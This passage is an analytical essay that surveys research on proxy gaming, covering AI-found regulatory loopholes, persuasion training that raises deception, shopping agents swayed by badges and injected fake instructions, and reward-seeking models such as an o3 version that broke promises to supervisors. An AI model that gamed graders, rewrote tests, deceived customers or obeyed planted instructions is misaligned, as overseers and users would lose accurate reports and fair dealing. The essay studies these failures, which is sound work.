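Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, although the list of patches may have been a hint. Liu and colleagues compared the model with three methods that made the same number of attempts without training. The table shows the share of the answer key that each method found.

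| Method | Real regulations | Invented systems | Fantasy versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of attempts | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated attempts with a growing list of patches | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Breeding new plans from earlier ones | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

On the real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that authorities had later closed, compared with 43 to 54% for the other methods. Its first successful plan in each system covered 44% of the amendments, barely more than the 43% for breeding. Its lead came from continuing to find different loopholes after the patches had closed the early ones.

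Training had no clear advantage on the invented systems, and two of the untrained methods did better on the fantasy versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model soon finds a planted loophole and then has little left to adapt to, whereas a real regulation has several weak points. Another possible explanation is that training partly taught the model to reproduce loopholes it had already learned, because the real ones came from news reports, forums and policy documents, the kind of text that language models learn from. In one system based on drug patents, the patches followed the same order as the real reforms.

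Memory probably doesn't fully explain the results. A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes planted in the invented and fantasy systems than models trained on those systems did. That figure is for the best of several saved versions, though, and picking the best one afterwards inflates the result, as it did on the chatbot leaderboard.

The simulated consequences are a more serious limitation. A plan that scores well with Gemini might fail once a judge or a suspicious bank clerk examines it. Gemini also decided whether each plan used the loophole that an amendment had closed. It agreed with the final human labels on 93 of 100 pairs, but the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83. Plans could also combine several tricks. In one system a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments, so the 61% may partly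 reflect how many tricks the model put into each plan.

The usual safeguards had little effect. Models often refused a direct request to find loopholes but almost never refused to maximise a score, even when the resulting plans were much the same. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring formula by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed the total share of loopholes found. When asked to review its own exploits, the trained model flagged only 37% of them.

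In five of the systems, training ran for 100 rounds instead of 10. Scores levelled off early, but new loopholes kept appearing despite the patches, and many later plans reused an earlier mechanism in a form that complied with the wording of the patch. American life insurers responded similarly to the finer capital rule of 2021 by moving towards private ratings, which the rule had not changed.

On these figures, a company that asks an ordinary model for many plans would find almost nine tenths as many of the known loopholes as one that trains a model for the purpose. If that holds outside the simulation, a regulator can't contain the problem by watching how AI developers train their models.

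### Training on what persuades

A seller doesn't need to break a rule if exaggerating works well enough. For *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title refers to an essay about competition that makes everyone worse off.

In the sales version, the model wrote two pitches for a product based on its real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose between the pitches. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice and, in a variant, also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the model to stay true to the product description. The election and social media versions worked the same way, using candidates' biographies and news articles respectively.

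El and Zou report that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The table lists all four runs for sales. The gain is how far the trained model's share of wins against the untrained model exceeded 50%.

| Model and training | Gain in wins (points) | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
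| Qwen, choices only | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The 14% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three extra misleading pitches among 1,024. An AI judge, GPT-4o, graded the pitches three times, and its figures for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, a wider spread than the effect of training. The largest rise in misleading pitches also came in the run with almost no gain in sales. If success in sales led to more deception, one would expect the largest rise where sales grew most.

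The social media results are stronger for Qwen and reversed for Llama. After training on choices and comments, Qwen's win rate rose by 7.5 points, while the share of its posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or about 32 extra posts. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In the elections, disinformation rose in all four runs, by 22% to 27% relative to a starting rate of 5% to 6%.

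The disinformation test flagged any number or statistic that did not appear in the source text. It therefore flags a correct figure that the model remembered and misses a false claim that contains no number. The populism test looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which are not necessarily false. El and Zou checked 20 examples by hand for each of the five tests. The hand labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of the 20 examples for four tests and on 16 for the fifth. That agreement is respectable, but when the measured rates are 1 or 2%, wrongly flagging even one honest message in a hundred would distort them badly. Twenty examples are too few to rule out an error rate that high.

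El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Populist language still rose by 19% on average, and misleading pitches by 18%. Disinformation in the elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In one part of the study, 38 people compared pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama's in 56.2% of 925 choices. The skill it learned on simulated customers seems to carry over to humans, but the participants bought nothing and never found out whether the pitches were true.

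The mechanism is still plausible, because a customer who cannot check a claim will reward an invented feature as readily as a real one, just as ChatGPT's users gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. But in a real shop, the customer eventually sees the product and can return it, leave a bad review or sue. El and Zou also expect that real users might punish fabrication. These checks work worst in elections, where voters cannot take back their votes, and against sellers who expect no repeat business, such as the fraudsters who advertise on Meta's platforms.

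### Machine buyers in a simulated market

If an AI agent does the buying, the seller has to influence a program instead of persuading a person. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project led by Microsoft, simulated markets in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. All the customers, restaurants and building contractors were invented. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

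Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The benefit from a purchase was

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Bansal and colleagues set the value at twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, its value is $40. An agent that finds a suitable restaurant for $18 gains $22 for its customer, while one that takes a $15 meal at a place without the outdoor seating loses $15.

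When the agents were given the three best-matching businesses at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading companies' models still did better than a buyer who picked the cheapest matching menu without knowing about the extras.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. Going from three results to 100 cut customers' total benefit by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, so an agent that could in principle read everything may not do so.

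The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. If businesses can win by replying a second sooner, they have less reason to improve the food or lower the price, and they compete on a proxy, reply speed, instead.

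How much this habit harms customers is less clear. The three businesses were identical in a companion test of list position. If the offers were equally good in this test too, taking the first one did no harm and saved time. Customers benefited less when lists were longer, which suggests that early acceptance hurts them when offers differ, but Bansal and colleagues present that link as a hypothesis.

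Some businesses in the experiment also cheated in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and text that imitated an instruction to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of these. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much easier to fool, and the fake instructions often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business. The more capable models mostly resisted better, so this weakness may shrink with time. The preference for first offers showed no such trend, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the strongest.

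### Badges, positions and rewritten descriptions

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop filled with real Amazon listings. An agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one for a typical shopper. The researchers shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so that any consistent shift in the agent's choices came from those changes.

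They summarised the choices with a standard statistical model in which each feature adds an amount *b* to a product's appeal. If a product starts with a probability *p* of being the agent's choice, adding the feature changes that probability to

p·eᵇ / (1 − p + p·eᵇ)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge had a *b* of 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a product being chosen by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A product with a 10% chance of being chosen rises to 0.289 / 1.189, or 24.3%. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the estimated effect of placing a product in the shop's top row, ignoring the product that has to move down.

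| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

When Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were the buyers, a seller gained about as much from a place in the top row as from being able to double the price. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the effect also appeared when they received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, which compares 29 models, also documents agents that kept choosing the same position in the list.

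These habits may be reasonable, because in a real shop the top row and the badge usually carry some information about which products other customers liked. The experiment assigned both at random, and the agents had no way of knowing that. People also favour products near the top of a page, and Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on human shoppers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent is easier to steer than its owner. The request was also vague. When told to put price first, the agents became more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, though position still had some effect.

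Sellers can respond by rewriting their listings. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI seller the page and each product's sales, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points.

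A better description may help the agent find a suitable product, which would not be gaming. The experiment did not measure whether buyers ended up with better products. It also changed one listing at a time, and the gains might largely cancel out if every seller did the same.

What worries me less in one shop could matter more across a whole market, because millions of customers may use the same few models.

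Wording that works on one copy of a model works on every copy, and a seller can test thousands of versions in private before publishing any. Human shoppers vary more and are slower to test. Demand also becomes unstable when many buyers use the same model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's preference moved from the bottom row to the top, and sales shifted even though the products had not changed. In a later version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues call for continuous auditing of such agents.

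### What live markets have shown so far

Evidence from real shops is scarce and mostly concerns assistants that work for the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), which reviews research on agents in markets, cites a 2025 study of live online shopping in which sellers' AI assistants raised sales and reduced returns. The fall in returns suggests that the assistants did not raise sales by exaggerating, which should disappoint more customers. A sales pitch also cannot easily influence whether customers later return what they bought. However, this is only one finding, and mildly disappointed customers may not bother to send anything back.

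No one has yet tested El and Zou's claim with an experiment in a real market. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (November 2026) proposes one. Shops would randomly assign consenting visitors to a general assistant that puts the buyer first, the same assistant with instructions to sell, or a model trained specifically to sell. Researchers would compare purchases, revenue, returns, complaints and unsupported claims. If the model trained to sell earned more without more returns or false claims, the fear that competition rewards deception would look exaggerated, at least for ordinary goods.

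### The case that agents will help

Economists have good reasons to expect AI agents to bring some improvement. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents will sharply reduce the cost of finding, comparing and negotiating over products. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who used the costs of trading in markets to explain much of how firms are organised. Their argument draws on economic theory and earlier research, without a new experiment, and one of the paper's five authors works for Amazon.

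Many proxies survive because buyers don't have time to check whether the goal is being met. People choose phone contracts that don't suit how much they call, for example, and phone companies profit from the mistake. An agent could read the contract, look at past bills and pick the cheapest suitable plan. If enough customers had such agents, companies would gain less from confusing terms and more from better products.

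Shahidi and colleagues also expect nudges and uninformative adverts to have little effect on capable agents. An agent could read a social media feed for its user and pass on only the posts worth seeing. A platform would then earn less by provoking people, because the agent would filter out provocative posts before the user saw them.

The mock shop results partly support this view. All three models were less likely to buy a product labelled as sponsored, but they gave far more weight to the shop's own badge and to which products it put in the top row. A shop that loses advertising income could start selling badges and top-row places instead, and agents would find it harder to discount this unlabelled influence. The models also responded strongly to small differences in ratings. With GPT-4.1, an extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being bought from 10% to 20%, which would make fake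 reviews more valuable.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market in which sellers and a platform can both exploit the habits of an AI agent that shops for every consumer. Six sellers choose how manipulative to make their descriptions, and the platform chooses how much their bids affect the ranking. Most experiments on AI buyers hold the platform's behavior fixed, even though the platform has the most control over what an agent sees.

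It therefore matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring themselves from agents that a platform lends them, like shoes at a bowling alley. The borrowed agent may work better because it has the platform's data, but it can steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. Like an investor using a rating that the issuer paid for, the customer relies on a party whose interests may differ from their own.

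Shahidi and colleagues describe other ways in which easier searching could bring less benefit than expected. Companies may respond by making prices harder to compare. Applicants who use agents to write job applications with almost no effort can flood employers, who then find it harder to pick the right person. Agents can also view and click on adverts, which makes view and click counts even poorer measures of human interest. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an empirical question, and the experiments so far are too artificial to answer it.

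Regulators could benefit more directly by running a search like SocioHack on a draft rule and closing the loopholes it finds. This would be cheaper than waiting for companies to find them, and nobody would yet have money at stake and lobby to keep them open. Liu and colleagues advise treating the results as hypotheses for human experts to check.

A search that found nothing would be weak reassurance, since even the best method missed 39% of the known loopholes in the real regulations. If officials patch a rule by blocking only the wording of one plan, the next search is likely to find the same trick in another form, so they would do better to change what the rule rewards.

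Closing a loophole is often harder than finding it. Gujarat's pollution board left out the back-checks that had worked in the experiment, and a draft in the European Parliament would suspend further corrections for plug-in hybrids.

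## How far the likeness to reward hacking holds

A hospital that cancels follow-up appointments to see new patients on time raises its score on a proxy at the expense of the goal, and so does a chatbot that learns to flatter. If these failures have the same cause, AI developers can learn a lot from audits and bonus schemes, and regulators can learn from experiments on models. The mathematics carries over fairly well. People and AI systems differ more in how they find ways to raise a score and in what else restrains them once they have found one.

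### The case for a shared mechanism

*Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza, 2024) makes the broadest claim. It argues that whenever rewards or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal. The paper calls this *proxy failure* and finds it in brains, economies and evolution. For instance, an addictive drug can set off the brain's dopamine signal without supplying anything the body needs. The paper accepts that the failure is often only partial, which fits the hospital targets. But the claim is too broad to predict much about how bad the damage will be or how soon it will come.

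The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has compared proxy failure more narrowly to overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. The comparison would make proxy failure a familiar technical problem with known remedies, such as stopping training early.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth tries to establish exactly when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth accepts the idea of proxy failure and disputes only an earlier explanation of it by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They modelled a world in which several good features compete for limited resources and a proxy counts only some of them. They proved that maximising the proxy eventually pushes every uncounted feature to its lowest possible level, because if any were still above the minimum, one could cut it slightly, shift the freed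 resources to a counted feature and score higher.

This does not yet prove that anyone ends up worse off. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, so the true value is x + y, but the proxy counts only happiness. Resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20, and neither feature can fall below zero. The table shows one possible path, starting with both features at 3. Happiness first rises by using up spare resources, and after that it can rise only if beauty falls.

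| Happiness (counted) | Beauty (uncounted) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true value rises by about a tenth and then falls well below where it began. But people who started at 2 and 2, with a true value of 4, would finish at the same 4.25 and be slightly better off. Whether the same proxy, pushed just as far, helps or hurts people therefore depends on how good their starting position was. This may partly explain why England's waiting-time targets did so much good in the early 2000s, when waits were very long.

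Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm doesn't capture this difference. As Neth points out, it implies only that maximising the proxy would be disastrous if the uncounted features could fall far enough, and sometimes they can't. It also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires some uncounted feature to be so important that any possible world with the minimum of it would be worse than the present one. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than doing nothing. It holds when the starting values are 3 and 3 but fails when they are 2 and 2.

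This is an improvement, and it is easier to apply to institutions than most of the theory. An official choosing a target can ask which uncounted things are going well now and how bad it would be to lose them. For the eye department, follow-up appointments would have been an obvious answer.

The result has limits, most of which Neth acknowledges. It covers only the long run and leaves out strategic behaviour, such as a bank playing one rating agency off against another. It also assumes that all features compete for the same resources. England's emergency departments are a counterexample. Patients who left sooner were also less likely to die, so work on the measured feature also improved an unmeasured one.

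### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in language models in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using human judges throughout would have been far too expensive, so a large "gold" model replaced them. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's judgements, then trained a language model to score well on the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

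They measured optimisation pressure by a distance *d*, the square root of a standard statistic (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for how far a model's outputs have moved from those it started with. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

picking the best of many answers: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β describe roughly how much the proxy helps at first and how quickly that benefit declines. When the model picks the best of many answers, quality peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

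The bonus model in the first section gave a net value of β − 2.5β², where β was the bonus rate. Replacing β with *d* gives d(1 − 2.5d), which has the same form as the formula for picking the best of many answers. The match is less remarkable than it looks, since most smooth curves that rise and then fall resemble a parabola near the top. The losses also have different sources, since the bonus model loses value to the cost of gaming, whereas Gao and colleagues found that the answers themselves got worse.

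Developers have since moved much of their training to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. Wang and colleagues argue that this shifts the problem rather than removing it. A program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes an experiment with four training games, each with a deliberate flaw, such as a proxy measure or a model that grades itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

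### Reward-seeking in 2026

A rise-and-fall curve is weak evidence of what a model has learned. The model may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is called *reward-seeking*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

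Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, even though the task is the same, the behaviour depends on what the model has learned about the grader.

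Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise, as a share of trials.

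| Stage of training | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% is the striking figure, because the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. The model could keep a promise, and mostly did once it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because both discussed honesty at length.

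The pattern was similar for harmless choices of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

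It is unclear how general this effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a training-course project published on 4 December 2026, reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This is some evidence that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking, though one course project doesn't overturn the o3 result.

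Variety in training might explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task and a trick works on only one. The trick can earn reward in about 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn it on every task. Training can therefore make the general habit dominant even if it was much rarer at the start. This is only a hypothesis, but it is worrying because developers otherwise have good reasons to vary training more.

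### People and models as optimisers

People search for tricks more slowly than a training run does, and often independently of each other. Gujarat's auditors may not have noticed within a year that errors in opposite directions cancelled out in their bonus formula. A training run tries many answers and repeatedly adjusts the model towards those that scored well. In SocioHack, ten rounds of training were enough to find most of the known loopholes in real regulations. Every copy of the trained model has learned the same trick, whereas one hospital's trick has to spread to others by imitation. Neth also expects proxy failure to matter more for AI, because developers apply a great deal of optimisation pressure and may use one system worldwide.

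None of this requires intent. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies it with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If *z* is a trait and *w* is how strongly selection favours whatever has it, then, leaving aside changes in the trait itself,

change in the average of z = covariance of w and z ÷ average of w

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to how often it is correct, the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. This increase of 0.1 is the covariance between confidence and correctness (0.05) divided by the overall share of correct answers (0.5). The rise occurs whether or not sounding confident helps the model reach the right answer.

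The experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tracked three internal features of a model during training on school mathematics problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction it moved, but how far it moved varied. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

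The Price equation also applies to a bond market. If lenient raters win more deals, the average rating becomes more lenient even if no agency changes its standards. The fact that the equation applies here is weaker support for a common cause than it might seem, because the equation is true by definition of anything that undergoes selection. It is useful for finding out which traits are spreading and how fast.

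Intent matters more for predicting what happens next. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. That is reward hacking, but it may be a narrow habit that involves no reasoning about the grader, and a developer can stop it by blocking skipped tests. A reward-seeking model may find another way to get the reward. The insurance clerks who learned to pay claims when in doubt differ in much the same way from Volkswagen's engineers, who designed their software around the test. A person's intent also affects their guilt, as the English court's definition of a defeat device shows, but courts have no comparable use for the intent of a model in training.

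People who dislike a measure can try to get it changed. Insurers, for instance, objected to the NAIC's study of private ratings before the NAIC withdrew it. A model in training cannot lobby its developers, and the closest equivalent is interfering with the measurement. Wang and colleagues distinguish four targets of reward hacking: surface features such as length, shortcuts such as invented reasoning, the grader's blind spots, and the tests, tools or logs themselves. A coding model that rewrites the tests it has to pass is exploiting the last of these, much like an ambulance trust that "corrects" its arrival times.

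Wang and colleagues also warn that when developers keep retraining the grader alongside the model, the two can develop the same blind spots. Something similar happened before 2008, when banks designed their CDOs with the rating agencies' own software. Lobbying at least brings objections into the open, which silent gaming does not. KBRA had a commercial interest in attacking the Columbia estimate of rating inflation, but some of its criticisms were sound. Developers get little such help and have to find most of the faults in a reward themselves.

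People in institutions differ most from AI systems in what restrains them besides the measure. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a flawed reward to an employment contract, which can't cover every situation either. A worker told to move boxes will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract never mentions vases, because law and custom fill the gap. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes doesn't have law and custom to guide it. This difference explains much of why bad measures in institutions often do limited damage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage assumes teachers will do worthwhile work without a bonus, and Volkswagen had to pay heavy fines and compensation.

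But these restraints are uneven. Reputation did little to discipline the CDO raters, since the customers who could leave were the ones who wanted leniency. Exit can make measurement worse if honest auditors are the first to leave a trade that pays too little for proper measurements. Language models have somewhat more restraint than the robot, because they learn many human norms from text. The late o3 version had evidently learned what a promise is, but whether it kept one depended heavily on the grader. Since that version had no safety training, it is a poor guide to how released models behave.

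Institutions face disagreement about what they should achieve, and AI developers have a version of the same problem. Car buyers gained from false fuel figures while the public bore the climate damage, so the two groups would not agree that the test had failed. Neth's condition needs a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, and these groups would rank them differently. In AI, training on human preferences reduces the views of many people to a single number, as Wang and colleagues observe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy add in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. A judge who prefers long answers because careful answers tend to be long has put a guess about means into the reward. A school that pays teachers for hours spent at their desks would be making the same mistake.

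Developers have a clear advantage over researchers who study institutions, because they can copy a model and run it again. No researcher can make two copies of S&P as it was in 2006 and convince only one of them that issuers like strict ratings. The best evidence on institutions came from accidents, such as S&P's loss of business in 2011, or from rare experiments like the one in Gujarat.

Models are also easier to inspect than markets and institutions, though reading their reasoning can't replace experiments. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the o3 versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of their recorded attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42%. Inspection also requires access to the models. The o3 versions belong to OpenAI, and vigji could attempt a replication only because Olmo 3's developers had published versions of their model.

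### Institutional safeguards in AI training

Weaker incentives have the closest counterpart in AI training. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model. This is like an employer lowering a bonus rate and accepting a lower score in exchange for less gaming. The evidence for the penalty is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that it let a model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance, so it worked no better than stopping training early. They cautioned that this result might depend on their setup.

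*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2024) studies stopping early, which avoids the worst of the decline if somebody can tell when quality starts to fall. Neth considers this a plausible remedy for public policy too, but notes that harm may appear late or have other causes, and that laws can oblige officials to carry on. In the happiness and beauty example, the best possible combination is worth 6.64, while maximising the proxy ends at 4.25. Measuring and pursuing the true value instead would therefore be worthwhile if doing so used up less than about 2.4 of that value. A regulator deciding whether it can afford back-checks faces a similar calculation.

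Using several measures also has some experimental support. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) found that combining several reward models reduces the damage from overoptimization. One version trains on the lowest of the models' scores, whereas rating shopping selects the highest grade. The lowest score is too low on average, just as the highest is too high, but an answer can no longer succeed because a single model overrates it. The benefit shrinks when the models make the same mistakes, and adding more models of the same kind won't protect something that none of them measures.

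The evidence that independent graders help is much thinner for AI than for Gujarat's factory audits. Auditors there were lenient because the factories paid them, and having someone else pay them largely solved the problem. An AI grader isn't paid, so its independence has to mean making different errors from the model it grades, and a model that learns from another model's judgements inherits its blind spots. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) recommends treating the evaluator as a separate component, partly because it is the part most exposed to gaming. Researchers could then replace only the grader, which would be the natural way to test whether a different one helps. The paper proposes a vocabulary for such a test but reports no results from one.

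Held-out tests, which the model never trains on, work well against ordinary overfitting. Gao and colleagues used the gold model as one, and it detected the decline that the proxy missed. Held-out tests work less well against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what a new test rewards will pass it for the wrong reason. The two-copy method avoids this problem by changing what the model has learned about the grader instead of changing the questions. It requires access to the model's weights and a separate training run for each copy, so it suits developers and their invited partners better than outside inspectors. Højmark and colleagues recommend using it on versions saved during training, while developers can still change the reward.
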